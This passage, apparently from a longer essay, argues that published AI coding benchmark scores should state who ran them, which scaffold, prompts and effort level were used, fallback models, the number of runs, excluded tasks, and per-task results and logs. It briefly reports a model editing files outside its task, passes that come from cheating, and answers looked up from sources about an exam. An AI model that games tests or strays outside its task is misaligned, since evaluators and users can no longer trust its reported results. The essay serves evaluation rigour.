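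A published score should include its date because companies revise their tables. Vellum preserved an early copy of OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, which gives 42.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5, the same scores Anthropic had published. OpenAI's page now gives 44.5% and 52.6%, and Astra's score has risen from 57.7% to 57.9%.

Copying rivals' published scores favours a newly launched model when its developer tests it in the latest scaffold at the best effort level and the rivals' older scores come from less favourable settings. A prompt can have a similar effect. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, penalises changes to files outside the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes made such changes at high effort and that an instruction to be brief reduced them, but it reported the scores without that instruction. OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and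 unnecessary test files. Astra scored 64.5% on the benchmark's extended set, and OpenAI listed Fable 5.1 at 63.6%, the score Anthropic had published.

OpenAI printed the message in full and said that it resembles one in Codex and was not optimised for the test. This is good disclosure because it lets readers see that Astra's 0.9-point lead may come from the prompt.

Some companies try to avoid underrating their rivals. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using the more favourable of a rival's published score and Meta's own rerun. This helps keep a poor set-up from lowering a rival's score, but the resulting table can still mix scores from different protocols.

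Readers need to know the protocol whether a score is new or copied, because rerunning a rival's model can give a different score from the one the rival published. OpenAI retested three Claude models on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, using GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusting for the length of answers. Its scores were 2.4 to 4.0 points below Anthropic's.

### What to state beside a score

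Each of these fields prevents a particular mistake:

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test and when, with the source of any copied score | Taking a company's own result for an independent one |
| Benchmark version and task subset | Taking repaired or easier tasks for progress |
| Exact model, effort level and any fallback model | Crediting the named model with another model's work or with extra thinking |
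| Scaffold version and prompts | Crediting the model with what the scaffold added |
| Tools and network access | Taking a fix found online for an original one |
| Retrieval method and any files supplied | Assuming that the agent found the code itself |
| Feedback and number of attempts | Taking the best of several attempts for a first attempt |
| Time, token and turn limits, and hardware | Blaming the model for a slow server or a full memory |
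| Number of runs and an interval | Taking luck for a lead |
| Cost per task | Taking higher spending for better design |
| Excluded tasks and the treatment of errors | Taking a score on part of the benchmark for a score on all of it |
| Result for each task | Ranking systems whose results do not differ significantly |
| Run logs | Trusting passes that came from cheating or failures that came from a faulty grader |

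A few sentences can cover many of these fields. For its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, Anthropic names Claude Code in "bare" mode at maximum effort as its scaffold and Codex as the scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports 15 attempts per task for Fable 5.1 and a standard error of about 2 points. It also compares its scores for two older models with those on the public leaderboard, and they differ by 0.5 and 2.5 points. These details show that the comparison is between whole systems and that Anthropic's set-up gives results close to the public ones. The DeepSWE entry in the same document doesn't give enough detail to establish either point.

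Anthropic's ProgramBench result shows why a published score should disclose excluded tasks. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests, and it removed the six-hour time limit. Both choices are reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed them, but Fable 5.1's score of 87.6% is not comparable with a score on all 200 tasks under the time limit.

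How fallback is counted affects Fable 5.1's score, as it did Fable 5's. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback. Older Claude models helped in 23 of the 267 attempts, and counting all 23 as failures lowers the score to 79.03%.

Published comparisons often omit the scaffold. Only 11 of the 25 highest DeepSWE scores on LLM Reference are listed with one, although LLM Reference may have left out some that the original sources reported. Developers also use different scaffolds. Moonshot ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, while the developer of Nex-N2.5-Max used its own. For Qwen3.8-Flash, Alibaba reported the better of two results, one from Claude Code and one from mini-SWE-agent.

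Results for each task are easy to publish, but evaluators sometimes leave them out. Liu and colleagues had to exclude ten of the 22 submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal because those ten recorded only how many tasks the agent solved, not which ones. An evaluator who uses only some of the tasks should also make the selection reproducible. Datacurve's software can draw a random subset of DeepSWE from a stated seed number, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same tasks.

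Tenten recommends recording the model version, reasoning effort, scaffold and origin of the result when space is short. These fields should come first because without them a reader cannot tell whether a comparison is between models, scaffolds or whole systems. The number of runs should come next, since many leads are only one or two points.

### Proposed reporting standards

Existing proposals cover different parts of the list. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what the benchmark's developers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, evaluators should also publish a separate score on those.

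OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro show why the second score would help. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate old scores to exclude the tasks that OpenAI considered broken.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It did not describe the tasks, explain how it had checked them, or give scores for other companies' models, so readers could not judge what the test measured.

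In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a checklist for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the intended ability, whether the grader recognises success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limitations. They also describe a fault in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that counted empty responses as successes on some tasks.

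Both proposals mainly concern the benchmark's quality. They would help readers judge DeepSWE's tasks and tests but would not explain Fable 5.1's low score, because the companies could have run their agents differently even if the tasks were perfect. Liu and colleagues address that gap by asking leaderboards to record each pair of model and scaffold and to report which differences between systems the data can support. NIST's advice to publish transcripts covers the run logs.

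A useful standard would combine these proposals and divide the work. The benchmark's developers would document the tasks, the grader and any known faults once per version. Whoever runs an agent would document the agent's settings and results each time. Companies could then cite the benchmark's audit instead of repeating it in every announcement.

### Trade secrets, leaked tasks and cost

Companies may consider their prompts and context management trade secrets, which is a fair reason to withhold a scaffold's source code. That reason does not apply to most of the fields, because a competitor learns little from an effort level, a time limit or the number of runs.

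An auditor could check the rest in confidence. The company would give the auditor access to the scaffold, and the auditor would run it on an agreed set of tasks and check it for instructions written for those tasks. The auditor would then publish the score and the settings without revealing the prompts. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend entirely on the company selling the model.

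Benchmark owners already do something similar with private tasks. Cursor ran Fable 5.1 on CursorBench. Proximal tested four models on its FrontierSWE v2 benchmark, using its own scaffold and five trials per task. Anthropic quoted both sets of results. But Cursor sells competing models, so a company with no model of its own would be a better auditor.

Publishing logs could also leak the tasks into the training data of later models, because a log of a successful run usually contains the task description and a working fix. Datacurve's developers never submitted their DeepSWE solutions to the original repositories, which limits this risk, but publishing every successful log would undo much of that protection.

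Evaluators can list passes and failures by task number without revealing any solutions, and that list is enough for McNemar's test. They could publish logs only for retired tasks and let approved reviewers read the others. They can also report what a review of the logs found. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Anthropic had Opus 5 check every transcript for answers retrieved from sources about the exam, and counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

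Access to logs could help settle a disagreement about DeepSWE. Anthropic argues that the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution and reject some of Fable 5.1's more thorough work. Epoch AI says the tests check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. A reviewer with access to the failed patches could estimate how many points Fable 5.1 lost this way and whether other models lost as many. Without that review, Anthropic's explanation is plausible but does not justify adding points to Fable 5.1's score.

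The objection about cost applies mainly to repeated runs. Four runs of DeepSWE require 452 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.69 per task on CursorBench at maximum effort, so 452 attempts at that price would cost about $2,600. DeepSWE's longer tasks could well cost more, but the expense is small for a company launching a major model. A university group with less money can publish a single run, as long as it labels the result as one run and gives a suitably wide interval.

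Most of the other fields only need to be written down. Companies can put the details on a page linked from the announcement, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) does. But readers may miss information that is only on another page. The first version of Tenten's article presented Meta's own DeepSWE comparison as a third-party leaderboard result, and its author had to correct it. Companies should therefore state in the table itself who ran each test and in which scaffold.
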